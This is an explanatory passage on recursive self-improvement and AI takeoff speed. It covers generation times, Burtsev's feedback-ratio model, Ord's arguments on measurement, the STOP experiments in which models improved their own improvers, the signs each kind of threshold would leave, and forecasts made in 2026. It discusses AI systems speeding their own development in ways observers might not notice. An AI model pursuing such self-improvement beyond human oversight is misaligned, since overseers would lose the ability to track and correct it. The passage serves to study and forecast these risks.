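He thinks generation time is very unlikely to approach zero. A system can redesign its scaffold in seconds, but the scaffold is only a small part of what makes AI better at research, and other parts take much longer to improve. Suppose each generation of AI is 10% more capable than the last. At one generation a year, capability grows by 10% a year. If AI gradually shortens generation time to one month, growth accelerates until capability slightly more than triples every year. If a month is the shortest possible generation time, growth then continues at that rate until capability nears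 some limit and growth slows. Faster-than-exponential growth therefore ends when generation time stops falling, which can happen long before AI reaches its limit.

Burtsev reaches a similar result in his model. However much research a laboratory does, the extra progress from a small gain multiplies by at most the feedback ratio in each development cycle. With a ratio of 1.25, the extra progress can grow by at most 25% a year if a cycle takes a year, and by about 144% a year if it takes three months.

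None of this makes a takeoff slow enough to be safe. Even if AI made research only ten times as fast and the speed-up never increased, a decade of progress would happen every year.

### What an observer would see

Each kind of threshold would leave different signs, and human help would hide some of them.

| Kind of threshold | If the system works alone | If people help |
|---|---|---|
| Starting threshold | Failed attempts, then gains that last | Steady progress, with a growing share from AI |
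| Feedback ratio passing 1 | Doublings that take longer and longer, then less and less time | The same, but larger budgets can look similar |
| Capability bands | Gains, a stall, and perhaps a jump once something gets the system across | Shorter stalls, or none if people supply the missing design |

A laboratory could pass the starting threshold without noticing. In the STOP experiments, the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 became clear only because researchers left each model to work on its own improver. People were still doing nearly all AI research at the time, so an observer could have learned almost nothing about this difference from the overall pace of progress. To find the threshold, researchers need to let systems of different capability try to improve themselves without human help and see which succeed.

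The second kind of threshold is also hard to see, because in Burtsev's model the rate at which gains amplify rises smoothly from zero as the feedback ratio passes 1. Ord adds that even a clear acceleration doesn't tell us where growth will end up. If a measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it would be growing faster than exponentially, but if the pattern continued, the measure would still be finite on every future date.

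The choice of measure can also mislead. Suppose a system fails once in 100 tasks, then once in 1,000, and then never. The average number of tasks between failures has gone to infinity, but the system's success rate has only risen from 99% to 100%. Ord notes that METR's time horizons work somewhat like this. An AI with an infinite time horizon could reliably do tasks of any length like those in the test, but might still lack creativity or learn slowly from experience. Ord thinks governments might do better to require laboratories to report their generation times.

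Of the three, only bands would produce a real jump, and a long stall could make it larger. If the available computing power doubled every year during a five-year stall, the first system across the gap would have 32 times as much as it would have had at the start. Its gains would be most sudden if the new design could use all that computing power at once and each further round of self-improvement took only days. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes a similar sudden takeoff, in which a single insight takes AI from far below the human level to at or above it. But the same system might soon reach the top of its new band, so we could not judge from a fast start how far it could go.

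### Forecasts in 2026

Writers in 2026 disagreed about how long an acceleration could last. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues simulated growth with continuous equations, and it became infinite within six years. In August, Ord judged such growth less likely than these models suggest, because generation times probably have a minimum, but he still considered dangerously fast progress possible. In October, METR tentatively saw no bottleneck for Anthropic within the next 12 months.

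*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* is more skeptical about what faster model development can achieve, arguing that many of the obstacles are structural and will not disappear with speed alone. It does expect increasingly capable AI agents to help find new architectures in the coming decade, but at first by working with researchers rather than on their own.

These views conflict less than they seem, since research could speed up for a year and still meet a structural obstacle within the following ten years. The forecasts differ mainly on whether software changes, training new models or building chip factories will determine the speed of takeoff.
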